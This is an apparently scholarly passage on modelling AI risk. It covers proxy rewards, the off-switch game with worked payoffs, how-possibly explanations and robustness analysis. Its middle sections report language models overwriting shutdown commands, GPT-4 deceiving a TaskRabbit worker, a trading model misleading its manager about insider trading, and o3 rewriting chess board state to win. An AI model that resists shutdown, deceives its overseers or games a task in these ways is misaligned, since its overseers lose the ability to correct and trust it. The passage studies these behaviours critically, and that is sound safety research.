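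The theorem describes a much stranger world than the story does. If rewards are independent, someone who learns that a blackout on Monday is bad has learned nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Human preferences don't work like that, and a reward model is useful only because it can generalize from its training examples.

The claim about terabytes depends heavily on this assumption. With T at 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. b might be that small if an outcome is a record of everything the agent observes, because almost all possible records are noise. But if similar outcomes had similar rewards, a designer could exclude most of the noise with a short instruction.

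Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that *a* could still be tiny, but their argument assumes a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable.

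That condition greatly affects the minimum. Suppose the most attainable group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reachable. If either all of them are reachable or none are, a is 0.001, and with D at 4 bits the proxy needs at least 4,000 bits. If their chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is reachable, and the minimum falls to about 6 bits. Real outcomes probably fall between these two cases.

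The designer in the model also has to specify the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Real developers can watch what a system does and revise its reward. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such revisions to reduce the risk.

The assumption of unlimited optimization fits current systems less well. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such systems do not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective once deployed, and leave open when they would be safe. Developers also often train language models to stay close to their pretrained versions. Marklund and colleagues prove that under a similar restriction, and a mild further condition, even a proxy with very little information can do better than the uninformed baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Today's training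 resembles this restricted case more than the case in which the agent causes a catastrophe.

To use Sugden's pattern of prediction, we would need to know that the modeled cause operates in the real world. Current systems give good evidence that proxies are imperfect and that AI agents sometimes exploit them, but not that any system maximizes a fixed proxy without limit.

### The wise fool

The agent in this model knows everything relevant about its environment but acts on no information about people's wishes beyond what the proxy contains. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a similar combination the wise fool problem, one of five challenges he raises for formal arguments about power-seeking. He objects that the AI agents in these arguments are wise enough to disempower humanity despite active opposition, yet too foolish to represent and respond to the reasons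 against doing so.

Thorstad applied this objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent adds up the value of different regions of the universe and takes resources from regions it values less. He argued that anyone who thinks superintelligent agents would have such simple preferences needs to explain why. Agents with other preferences, he argued, could resist harmful trade-offs in ways philosophers have already described, such as by accepting moral constraints or being averse to risk.

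The objection resembles Sugden's complaint about agents who are hyper-rational in one context and follow rules of thumb in another. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the problem is the assumption that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. Under that assumption, an agent could know exactly which outcomes it can reach and still have no idea which of them its designer wants. But a real environment includes people and what they say and write, so an agent that understood it completely would know a lot about human preferences.

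Marklund and colleagues could reply that the agent would make the same choice even if it knew exactly what the designer wanted, because it chooses by the proxy. An agent can coherently pursue a rigid goal with great ingenuity, as an obsessed character in a novel might. Sugden objects to arbitrary mixtures, but this mixture of ingenuity and rigidity would have a good explanation if training made agents more capable while keeping them fixed on the proxy.

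Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that training works this way. A system may learn to optimize internally for something other than what developers reward during training, or it may not learn to optimize anything. He also cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many humanlike moral judgments, but this is evidence about what they understand, and he treats their motivation as a separate question. For example, a coding agent that alters a test might still be able to explain that its user wanted working code.

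Researchers could test this by asking agents what their users want, then observing what the agents do when the reward favors something else. Marklund and colleagues' combination of wisdom and foolishness becomes more credible the more often agents understand what their users want but pursue the reward anyway.

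## How-possibly and how-actually explanations

A model may describe a cause that is credible but wrong, and the model that traces sycophancy to a mistaken belief might be an example. Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify what did bring it about. The three-state robot provides a how-possibly explanation of why an AI system might avoid shutdown. Anyone who claims that it also explains why a particular system did so needs evidence about that system.

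### A disagreement about the difference

The distinction goes back to the philosopher of history William Dray. Carl Hempel had argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and earlier conditions, which shows that it had to happen. Dray (1957) replied that people sometimes want to know only how an event was possible. For example, a woman whose cat has got out of a locked house may be puzzled because she thought escape was impossible. Learning that the bathroom window was open solves the puzzle, even though it doesn't prove that the cat was bound to escape. Dray considered such explanations complete.

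Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, made the opposite view prominent. He held that a story about how a trait could have evolved is an incomplete explanation, which biologists turn into a how-actually explanation by gathering evidence. Patrick Forber instead divided how-possibly explanations by subject. Some are about what evolution can produce in general, while others are about the histories a particular lineage might have had. More evidence about one lineage would not turn a general explanation into an account of that lineage's history.

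Simulations raise the same problem. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in stripes in some dry regions, and simple simulations can produce very similar stripes. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, asked when such a simulation explains the natural pattern, and noted how little philosophers agreed on the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argued that a how-possibly explanation establishes that something is a possible explanation, a how-actually explanation establishes that it is the actual one, and a model only provides evidence for either claim. On this view, nobody can tell from the three-state robot's equations alone which kind of explanation it gives, because that depends on what other evidence there is.

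Showing that something is possible also differs from explaining how it is possible, which is the central distinction in *How to Explain How-Possibly*. If an AI system avoids shutdown once, we know that this can happen, but the incident alone doesn't explain how. The three-state model offers an explanation, but it doesn't show that any real machine could work that way.

### Two meanings of "could"

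The philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien divide how-possibly explanations into two kinds, because "could" has two meanings. Something is epistemically possible if what we know doesn't rule it out. It is objectively possible if the world allows it, whether or not anyone knows this. Suppose everyone in an office has forgotten the three-digit code to a safe. All thousand codes are epistemically possible, since for all they know any of them could open the safe, but only one will.

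To show that an explanation is epistemically possible, a modeler has to check that it doesn't conflict with anything we know. To show that it is objectively possible, the modeler needs positive evidence that the proposed cause can exist and can produce the effect. A how-actually explanation needs further evidence that the cause was present and did produce the effect in the case being explained.

For example, suppose an AI system avoids shutdown, and one proposed explanation is that it is pursuing a goal. This explanation is epistemically possible if nothing we know about the system rules out such a goal. It is objectively possible only if systems of that kind can acquire such a goal and avoid shutdown in order to pursue it.

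The less we know about future AI systems, the easier it is to show that an account of their behavior, whether alarming or reassuring, is epistemically possible, meaning consistent with what we know. Such a possibility can therefore be a good reason to investigate the account, but a weak reason to expect it to be true. The possibility can also disappear when we learn more, as it does for 471 once someone has tried it.

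*Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the philosopher John Norton thinks calling an event possible is defensible only if the evidence allows it. It also notes that many philosophers have treated how-possibly models mainly as steps toward how-actually explanations, although a model can also explore possibilities that never become actual. Arguments about advanced AI often need models for this second purpose, since they concern events that have not happened and that people hope to prevent.

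Michela Massimi argues that scientists can learn what is objectively possible by imagining hypothetical cases within the limits set by physical laws. This is harder for AI because physical laws rule out very few of the ways a machine might choose. The limits on what training can produce are more relevant, but they are much less well understood.

### Refuting a claim of impossibility

Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can learn about the world even from a model that doesn't resemble it. Learning here means justifiably changing our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. He calls such models minimal. Fumagalli's *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* quotes a definition on which they "lack any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world", are not constrained by natural laws and isolate no real causes.

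The change comes from refuting a belief that something is impossible. Suppose someone believes that a city can't become sharply segregated unless many residents strongly want it to. Schelling's grid produces sharp segregation from mild preferences. If they accept the grid as a relevant possibility, they should become less confident, even though the grid doesn't show what happened in any real city. Grüne-Yanoff thinks people accept such a possibility when they find the model credible.

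Roberto Fumagalli's *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) criticizes defenders of this view for not explaining which features of a minimal model make learning possible. It argues that people can't learn about a real target from such a model without adding information or assumptions about the target. In the segregation example, the added assumption is that real people could have the preferences in the model and move roughly as the coins do. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept every result about the grid and still believe that mild preferences never segregate a city.

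Defenders have replied that the dispute confuses epistemic possibility with objective possibility, and that minimal models can justify claims about objective possibility. Fumagalli rejects this too, but he allows that people may learn what is possible from highly idealized models, such as those that leave out known causes or distort the target to make the mathematics manageable. He objects to models that have no connection to the target, and he suggests giving up the strictest definition of a minimal model.

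How closely a model needs to resemble the world depends on which claim of impossibility it is meant to refute. The claim "no expected-utility maximizer would ever do X" covers everything that fits a mathematical definition, so one imaginary maximizer that does X refutes it, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd. But "no AI system that people could build would ever do X" is a claim about the real world. Refuting it with a model also requires showing that people could build a system like the one in the model, so Fumagalli's objection applies.

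### The off-switch game

People sometimes state the shutdown argument as the claim that no maximizer would let people switch it off. The off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, provides a counterexample. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human. Deferring means proposing the action and leaving its off switch working while the human decides whether to allow it.

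The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action is good. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value, they will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore defers, even though there is a 40 percent chance that the human will switch it off.

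This robot maximizes expected utility exactly and still lets the human switch it off, so the claim that no maximizer would do so is false. The human knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot can benefit from that knowledge only if the human can stop it. The robot doesn't need a reward for obedience or any wish to be off.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. If e is 0.1, deferring is worth 5 and the robot still defers. If e is 0.5, deferring is worth 1 and the robot acts without asking. The robot defers only when e is below 0.4.

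The limit of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the action is good with probability p and the human errs with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting when e is less than 1 − p, and better than switching off when e is less than p. If the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good, it will defer only to a human who errs less than 5 percent of the time.

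The game doesn't refute most of the verbal argument. Bostrom claimed only that many intelligent agents would have a reason to keep existing, and one exception is consistent with that. The game also doesn't show whether anyone can train an AI system to want what is best for a person and to stay suitably uncertain about what that is. So although it refutes the mathematical claim of impossibility, it provides little evidence about which systems people can build.

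### When an uncertain robot doesn't defer

A robot that wants what people want but is unsure what that is will not always let them switch it off, although the off-switch game could suggest that it will. In the version of the game with an unreliable human, the robot acts without asking when e is above 0.4. Two later models provide different counterexamples.

Ryan Carey (2018) considered programming errors, which can remove the robot's incentive to defer by making its model of what people value wrong. In the example above, suppose an error makes the robot 98 percent sure that its action is good, when the correct figure is 60 percent. The human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.3, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth only 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. The robot is still slightly uncertain and still wants what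 the human wants, but it ignores the human because of the error that the human most needs to correct.

Garber and colleagues studied a partially observable version of the game, in which the human doesn't see everything the robot sees. In this version, the robot can have a reason to avoid the off switch even if the human never reasons badly and the robot's model has no mistakes.

A small example shows why. A robot is about to ship a machine part. Only the robot can see whether the box contains a standard or a special part, and only the human knows which of the two the customer needs. The robot can ship the box, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision, but it can't tell the human what is in the box. The four combinations are equally likely:

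| | Customer needs standard | Customer needs special |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains standard part | +10 | −2 |
| Box contains special part | −10 | +8 |

Suppose the robot always waits. If the customer needs a standard part, the shipment is worth 0 on average to the human, who can't see what is in the box. If the customer needs a special part, the shipment is worth 3 on average, so the human allows it. This plan is worth 1.5 overall.

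The robot and the human can do better if the robot ships standard parts without asking and waits only when the part is special. Always shipping standard parts is worth 4 on average. When the robot waits, the human can infer that the part is special and allow the shipment only if the customer needs one, which is also worth 4 on average. This plan is worth 4 overall, more than any other. But the robot bypasses the human whenever the part is standard, and in half of those cases a human who could see into the box would have stopped it.

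If the human could see what was in the box, the robot could wait every time and the best plan would be worth 4.5. In this example, then, the robot avoids the off switch because the human lacks information, and better communication would remove its reason for doing so.

Both generalizations are false. Some maximizers let people switch them off, and some do not, even though they share people's goals and are uncertain what those goals are. The claims that remain are conditional on how sure the robot is, how often the human errs, whether the robot's model is correct, and what the robot and the human can each see. An experimenter can vary each of these conditions, so the conditional claims are more useful for designing experiments than either generalization.

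### How a model can reach a how-actually explanation

In *How Could Models in Economics Possibly Provide ‘How-Actually’ Explanations?*, Çevik (2025) argues that philosophers underestimate simple models by treating them almost entirely as sources of how-possibly explanations. One of his examples is the price of personal computers. IBM launched its first PC in 1981 at around $7,000, with very little competition. Compaq, Dell and others then entered the market, and prices fell. Economists explain the fall with the textbook model of perfect competition, in which new firms increase supply and so lower the price. No real market meets all the model's assumptions, but Çevik thinks the model still gives the actual explanation in this case.

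Çevik's argument depends on stating precisely what the model is meant to explain. Many questions of the form "Why did this happen?" mean "Why did this happen instead of that?" Paul Krugman's core-periphery model, in which economies of scale and low transport costs draw firms together, can help explain why industry clusters instead of spreading out. It can't explain why industry clustered in one town instead of another, since that depends on factors outside the model. Çevik thinks it is unreasonable to reject a model for not explaining something it isn't meant to explain. He argues that once the alternatives are fixed, whether the model explains why one happened instead of the other is an objective matter.

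Çevik adds that a true model may not apply to a particular case. A model which shows that a result follows from certain conditions applies to a case only if those conditions hold there.

The computer example also needs evidence about rival causes. In the same model, cheaper components would have lowered prices even if no new firm had entered the market. Showing that competition was responsible would require evidence that separates the two causes, such as data on whether IBM's profit margins shrank along with its prices. Çevik says that profits fell for most suppliers, which fits his explanation better than cheaper components alone. The model helps explain why that evidence matters, but the evidence itself comes from the market.

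### Language models that avoid shutdown

Experimenters have observed language models avoiding shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of math problems and, partway through, asked them to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

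One clear case is enough to show that a current system can do this, without a formal model. Explaining why it happened or predicting how often it will happen elsewhere is harder. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to try). One system might try to prevent a shutdown without knowing which commands would do it, while another might know the commands but use them only when someone tells it to.

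An overwritten command has at least three possible explanations. The system may favor its own continued operation whatever its task, which is self-preservation. It may instead pursue its task so persistently that it treats shutdown as an obstacle. This is closest to Omohundro's chess robot, which had no fear of death. Or its instructions may conflict. A model told to answer as many problems as possible, and also to shut down before it has finished, cannot fully follow both instructions.

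The off-switch game suggests how conflicting instructions could produce this behavior in a system that is trying to help. Suppose the system is 90 percent sure that the user wants the remaining problems solved. With the payoffs used earlier, it will go ahead if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the shutdown request is a mistake. An instruction to finish no matter what makes both beliefs more likely. This is only a how-possibly explanation, since nobody has shown that language models make this calculation, but it predicts that clearer instructions will change the behavior.

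A rate of shutdown avoidance can't by itself identify the cause, because all three explanations are compatible with a high or a low rate. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the rate differently depending on the cause:

| Change to the experiment | If instructions conflict | If the system pursues its task too persistently | If the system preserves itself |
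|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown has priority | Avoidance falls sharply | Avoidance continues | Avoidance continues |
| Request shutdown when no task remains | Avoidance falls sharply | Avoidance falls sharply | Avoidance continues |
| Ask the system to abandon the task but stay on | Similar disobedience | Similar disobedience | Less disobedience |

A few runs of the right test can strongly favor one explanation over another. Suppose that, once the instructions clearly give shutdown priority, a self-preserving system would still avoid shutdown in 25 percent of runs, and a system that was only confused would do so in 1 percent. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of seeing no avoidance in 20 runs would be about 0.3 percent under self-preservation and 82 percent under confusion, so that result would favor confusion by more than 250 to 1. A thousand more runs with the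 original ambiguous instructions might not favor either explanation.

Even then, the clearer instruction might have outweighed a push toward self-preservation without removing it, as the owner's bonus for shutting down does in the three-state model. The second change helps because it removes the conflict without adding a stronger instruction. If the system also shuts down readily when it has nothing left to do, self-preservation is a much less likely explanation for the original result.

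### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues argue that much research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, had not distinguished between such explanations. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings.

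The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and analyzed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange and had no grammatical structure. Nim could have been signing almost at random until he got what he wanted. Earlier researchers' claim that apes had learned language was a how-possibly explanation of what they saw, and they had not ruled out this simpler one.

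Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theoretical motivation, and exaggerates its findings. They stress that not every criticism applies to every study, and that they take the risk of scheming seriously. One well-known anecdote comes from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on that model. GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

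Anecdotes are still enough for some purposes. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then sometimes misled its manager about it. The experimenters called the result an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely the behavior was in practice. That is the right use of a single case, because it refutes the claim that no model would ever do this without being told to deceive, but doesn't show how often models do it.

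Rates can mislead as well, if the definition behind them is too broad. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that it often cheated. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 percent. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a model that is bad at chess makes such moves too.

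Summerfield and colleagues object that shutdown experiments lack a comparison. When a model wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down, researchers can report that it tries to avoid shutdown, which sounds alarming. They propose giving models an equally contradictory pair of instructions on a harmless subject. An experimenter could, for example, tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If models waver just as much over desserts, the shutdown results may show only how models handle contradictions.

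A similar result for desserts would not make the shutdown results harmless, because a system that overwrites a shutdown command out of confusion has still escaped its user's control. It would affect what developers should do, however, since clearer instructions might be enough for a confused system but not for one that preserves itself.

Summerfield and colleagues also question whether words like "pretending" and "willing" suit systems that can play many roles. They compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of the actor's own desires or behavior off stage. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one scenario. It is less reassuring when the system has real tools, because a language model playing a character who resists shutdown can overwrite a real command. To predict whether it will do this again, researchers need to know which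 instructions and situations lead it to play that role.

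## Robustness analysis: what agreement between models shows

Experimenters can investigate why a language model overwrites a shutdown command by changing its instructions and watching what it does. When a system doesn't exist yet, researchers can change only their formal models of it. Robustness analysis does this systematically, by deriving one result from several models with different assumptions to learn which assumptions the result depends on. The best-known early account of the method comes from biology. Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement between models is a reason to believe anything about the world.

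### The intersection of independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins discussed how to study populations that evolve, compete and change in number all at once. A faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and even a solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore simplify, but they can't be sure whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the details of the simplifications.

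Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he called the finding a robust theorem. He wrote, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* says that Levins was not offering a method that guarantees the truth.

Levins's own example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to live in a wider range of conditions. One model had two kinds of environment and assumed that every type of organism copes equally badly with departures from its ideal conditions. Another had a continuous range of environments and fixed only the total fitness that a population could spread across them. Levins used both models to find the best possible population, and both ignored genetics,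 so he added a third model with a single gene in two variants, which led to the same conclusion.

### Weisberg's procedure and the Volterra principle

The philosopher Michael Weisberg turned Levins's idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models and look for a result that they all imply, which Weisberg calls the robust property.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces this result.
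3. Say what the structure and the result correspond to in the world, and state the robust theorem: other things being equal, if the common causal structure is present, the robust property will follow.
4. Investigate what would break the connection, so that "other things being equal" has some definite content.

The standard example is the Volterra principle, named after the mathematician Vito Volterra. According to the principle, a general pesticide, which kills both predators and prey, raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. A farmer who sprays a field to get rid of an insect may therefore end up with more of it.

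In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m. The constant a measures how efficiently predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators for each prey eaten. The two populations are in balance when the number of prey, V, is m/(ab) and the number of predators, P, is r/a. Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.5 per month, m is 0.3 per month, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The populations then balance at 300 prey and 50 predators. A pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.1 per month lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.4, which moves the balance to 400 prey and 40 predators. The number of prey rises because predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers, and the number of predators falls because prey that die faster can feed fewer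 of them.

This model is wrong in obvious ways. For example, the prey would multiply forever without predators. A second model can limit the prey to 1,000 by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/1000). The populations now balance at 300 prey and 35 predators without the pesticide, and at 400 prey and 20 predators with it. The predator numbers differ from those in the simpler model, but the pesticide still raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators, so the principle doesn't depend on unlimited growth.

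*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) distinguished three kinds of robustness and found that the Volterra principle has all of them. Parameter robustness means the result survives changes in the numbers. Structural robustness means it survives changes in the causes the model includes, such as the limit on prey. Representational robustness means it survives a change in the type of model. Weisberg and Reisman tested this last kind by building models that follow individual animals instead of population totals.

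The fourth step of the procedure is easy here. If the pesticide kills at a rate of 0.6 per month, the prey die faster than they can breed in either set of equations, and both species disappear. "Other things being equal" must therefore exclude very heavy doses.

### The case against agreement

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that agreement of this kind is evidence for the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

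1. If we know that one of the models is true, their agreement establishes the result, because the true model implies it, whichever one that is.
2. If we don't know this, agreement supports the result only if the models err independently.
3. Biologists normally know that all their models are false.
4. Levins's models share a biological assumption by design, so they don't err independently.
5. So the agreement of Levins's models doesn't support the result.

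Independence matters for models for the same reason it matters for witnesses. If three witnesses each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong and have never spoken to each other, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.008. If all three faithfully repeat a story from the same person, who has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is still 0.2.

Levins had found a case of worthless agreement himself. One theorem held that a species with a higher rate of increase, r, will have a smaller average population. It follows from a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population size and K is the number the environment can support. It also follows from a predator-prey model without K. But in both models a high r makes a sparse population recover faster and an overcrowded one crash faster, and nobody had meant r to represent crashes.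 Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if outside predators remove animals at a rate of px. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

Weisberg replied to Orzack and Sober that a robust theorem can have some support without direct evidence for it, because biologists already have reason to trust the mathematical framework as a way of representing populations. This argument helps support the Volterra principle, but it would help less in a field where nobody has yet tested the framework.

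Modelers can also sometimes satisfy premise 1 without knowing which model is true. Suppose one model assumes that prey can hide from predators and another assumes that they can't. One of these assumptions must be true of any population. If both models imply the result and are accurate in all other respects that matter, the result follows. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis along these lines for cases where the idealizations together cover the space of possibilities, but accepts that they don't always do so. For instance, two models with different hunting rates don't cover the infinitely many rates in between, so someone would have to show that the result holds for those too.

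### Guarding against errors of reasoning

Economists also spend much of their time deriving familiar results from new assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), argued that this is worthwhile because economists usually can't tell which of their idealizations are harmful.

Their argument separates substantial assumptions, which represent the causes of interest, from tractability assumptions, which only make the model solvable. Economists may have some evidence for the substantial assumptions, but they need both kinds to derive a result, and the result might depend on a false tractability assumption. If it still follows when they replace that assumption with a different one, they can be more confident that the substantial assumptions lead to it. This reduces the risk of a particular mistake in their reasoning, even though they have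 collected no new data.

One example comes from research on why firms cluster in the same region. In the models, firms cluster when large-scale production is much cheaper, firms have strong market power and transport costs are low. Some models assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Neither assumption is accurate, but firms cluster under both, so clustering seems to depend on the size of the transport costs and not on their exact form. *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), an early version of the argument, concludes that a critic can't fault such a result merely by pointing out that the iceberg assumption is false.

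Sugden objected that robustness analysis only compares models with one another. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) replied in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* that this objection takes the idea of a model as a stand-in for the world too literally. They think of a model as an aid to reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and of comparing models as a check on how reliable that reasoning is. On this view, robustness analysis can extend whatever support the substantial assumptions already have to the conclusions, much as the birthday calculation extended the teacher's beliefs about her pupils.

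### The assumptions that nobody varies

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argued that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. They think it is useful for discovering hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. One of their arguments concerns the idealizations that remain:

1. A family of models identifies a causal mechanism only if the result doesn't depend on any of their false assumptions.
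2. Modelers can replace some of these assumptions, but almost never all of them.
3. So the result may depend on a false assumption that nobody has replaced, and the robust theorem doesn't identify a causal mechanism.

Their example is Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Horn checked whether his result depended on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he didn't check other false assumptions this way. Cartwright's experiment on the polished sphere shows what can go wrong. An experimenter could repeat it on spheres of steel, glass and ice, and the body would travel in circles every time.

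Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubt that models are ever independent enough. Modelers take their alternative assumptions from the same standard set, and they may choose the ones that preserve the result they want. Sometimes a result is robust only because all the models in a field use the same mathematical framework.

Kuorikoski and colleagues answered in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They accepted that agreement between models can't replace tests against data, and that it gives no reason to believe a theorem whose core assumptions have no support. But they thought the argument about remaining idealizations asked for too much. Every model contains idealizations, so the argument would imply that no model represents a causal mechanism. By that standard, a model with a slightly inaccurate value for the gravitational constant wouldn't represent gravity at all. They said that confidence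 should instead come in degrees and increase as a community of modelers varies more of the assumptions. Checking a single assumption, as Horn did, is not enough to make a result credible.

Kuorikoski and colleagues also defended a weaker kind of independence. The straight-line and iceberg assumptions are not independent in every respect, since both make transport costs rise with distance, but that shared part is realistic. They are independent in the weaker sense that there is no prior reason to think their false parts affect the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues answered the worry about biased choices by pointing out that rival modelers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They conceded that if a whole field never questions its core assumptions, whatever the evidence for them, no amount of robustness analysis will bring it closer to finding causal mechanisms.

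The two sides also disagreed about a theorem from auction theory, which states that, under certain conditions, different types of auction bring in the same expected revenue. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova objected that the theorem fails when bidders' valuations depend on one another, as they often do. Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that robustness analysis is supposed to reveal this kind of failure, since economists learn from it that the theorem depends on a false assumption.

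They are right that a result can gain support before anyone has replaced every idealization. But they don't say how much support each replacement gives. Replacing nine idealizations out of ten gives little support if the tenth was always the most likely source of the result.

### Ruling out rival explanations

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) addresses this problem and drops the requirement of independence. Its main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown wondered whether the unusual size and shape of the grains caused the motion, but the pollen of other plants moved too. Other possible causes were a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited experiments like these as evidence that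 the motion comes from inside the liquid.

These experiments were not independent, because many of them used the same liquid and similar equipment, so a fault in one would have been a reason to suspect the others. Schupbach argues that each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. A new result rules out a rival explanation if we would expect that result under the preferred explanation and the opposite under the rival.

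Schupbach applies the same idea to models. Suppose a model gives some result, and there are three possible explanations. The result comes from the core mechanism with probability 0.5, from a tractability assumption T1 with probability 0.3, or from another tractability assumption T2 with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that only one explanation is correct.)

A second model replaces T1, keeps T2 and gives the same result. If the result had come from T1, it would have disappeared, so T1 can't be the explanation. The two remaining explanations, T2 and the core mechanism, had a combined probability of 0.7, so the core mechanism's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A third model replaces T1 in a different way but also keeps T2. Both remaining explanations imply that it will give the same result, so their probabilities don't change when it does.

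| Models that give the result | Core mechanism | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with T1 and T2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Add a model without T1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Add another model without T1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Add a model without T1 or T2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fifty more models that keep T2 would leave the probability at 0.71. Someone judging a set of models that agree should therefore count the assumptions that modelers have varied, not the models. (The 1 in the last row is too generous for real cases, where there may be explanations that nobody has thought of.)

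Replacing some assumptions also adds more support than replacing others. Schupbach shows that the gain depends on how plausible the rival explanation was before the new model ruled it out. If T1 had a probability of 0.05 and T2 had 0.45, replacing T1 would raise the probability of the core mechanism only from 0.5 to 0.53.

The replacement must also differ enough from T1. Suppose that, if T1 was responsible for the result, the new assumption is similar enough to have an even chance of producing it too. The probability that the core mechanism is responsible then rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.59. The similarity that worried Odenbaugh and Alexandrova makes agreement weaker evidence for the core mechanism in this case, but still some evidence.

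Replacing one assumption at a time can mislead when either of two assumptions, T1 or T2, is enough to produce the result. A model without T1 still gives the result because of T2, and vice versa, so the result seems to depend on neither. Only a model that replaces both can show that the result needs at least one of them.

A new model can be informative only if it could have failed to give the result. Biologists once saw bag-shaped structures called mesosomes in electron micrographs of bacteria. The structures didn't appear when samples were prepared in other ways, and scientists concluded that the original preparation had created them. In the invented example, if the result had disappeared along with T1, the probability of the core mechanism would have fallen to zero.

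### From the models to the target

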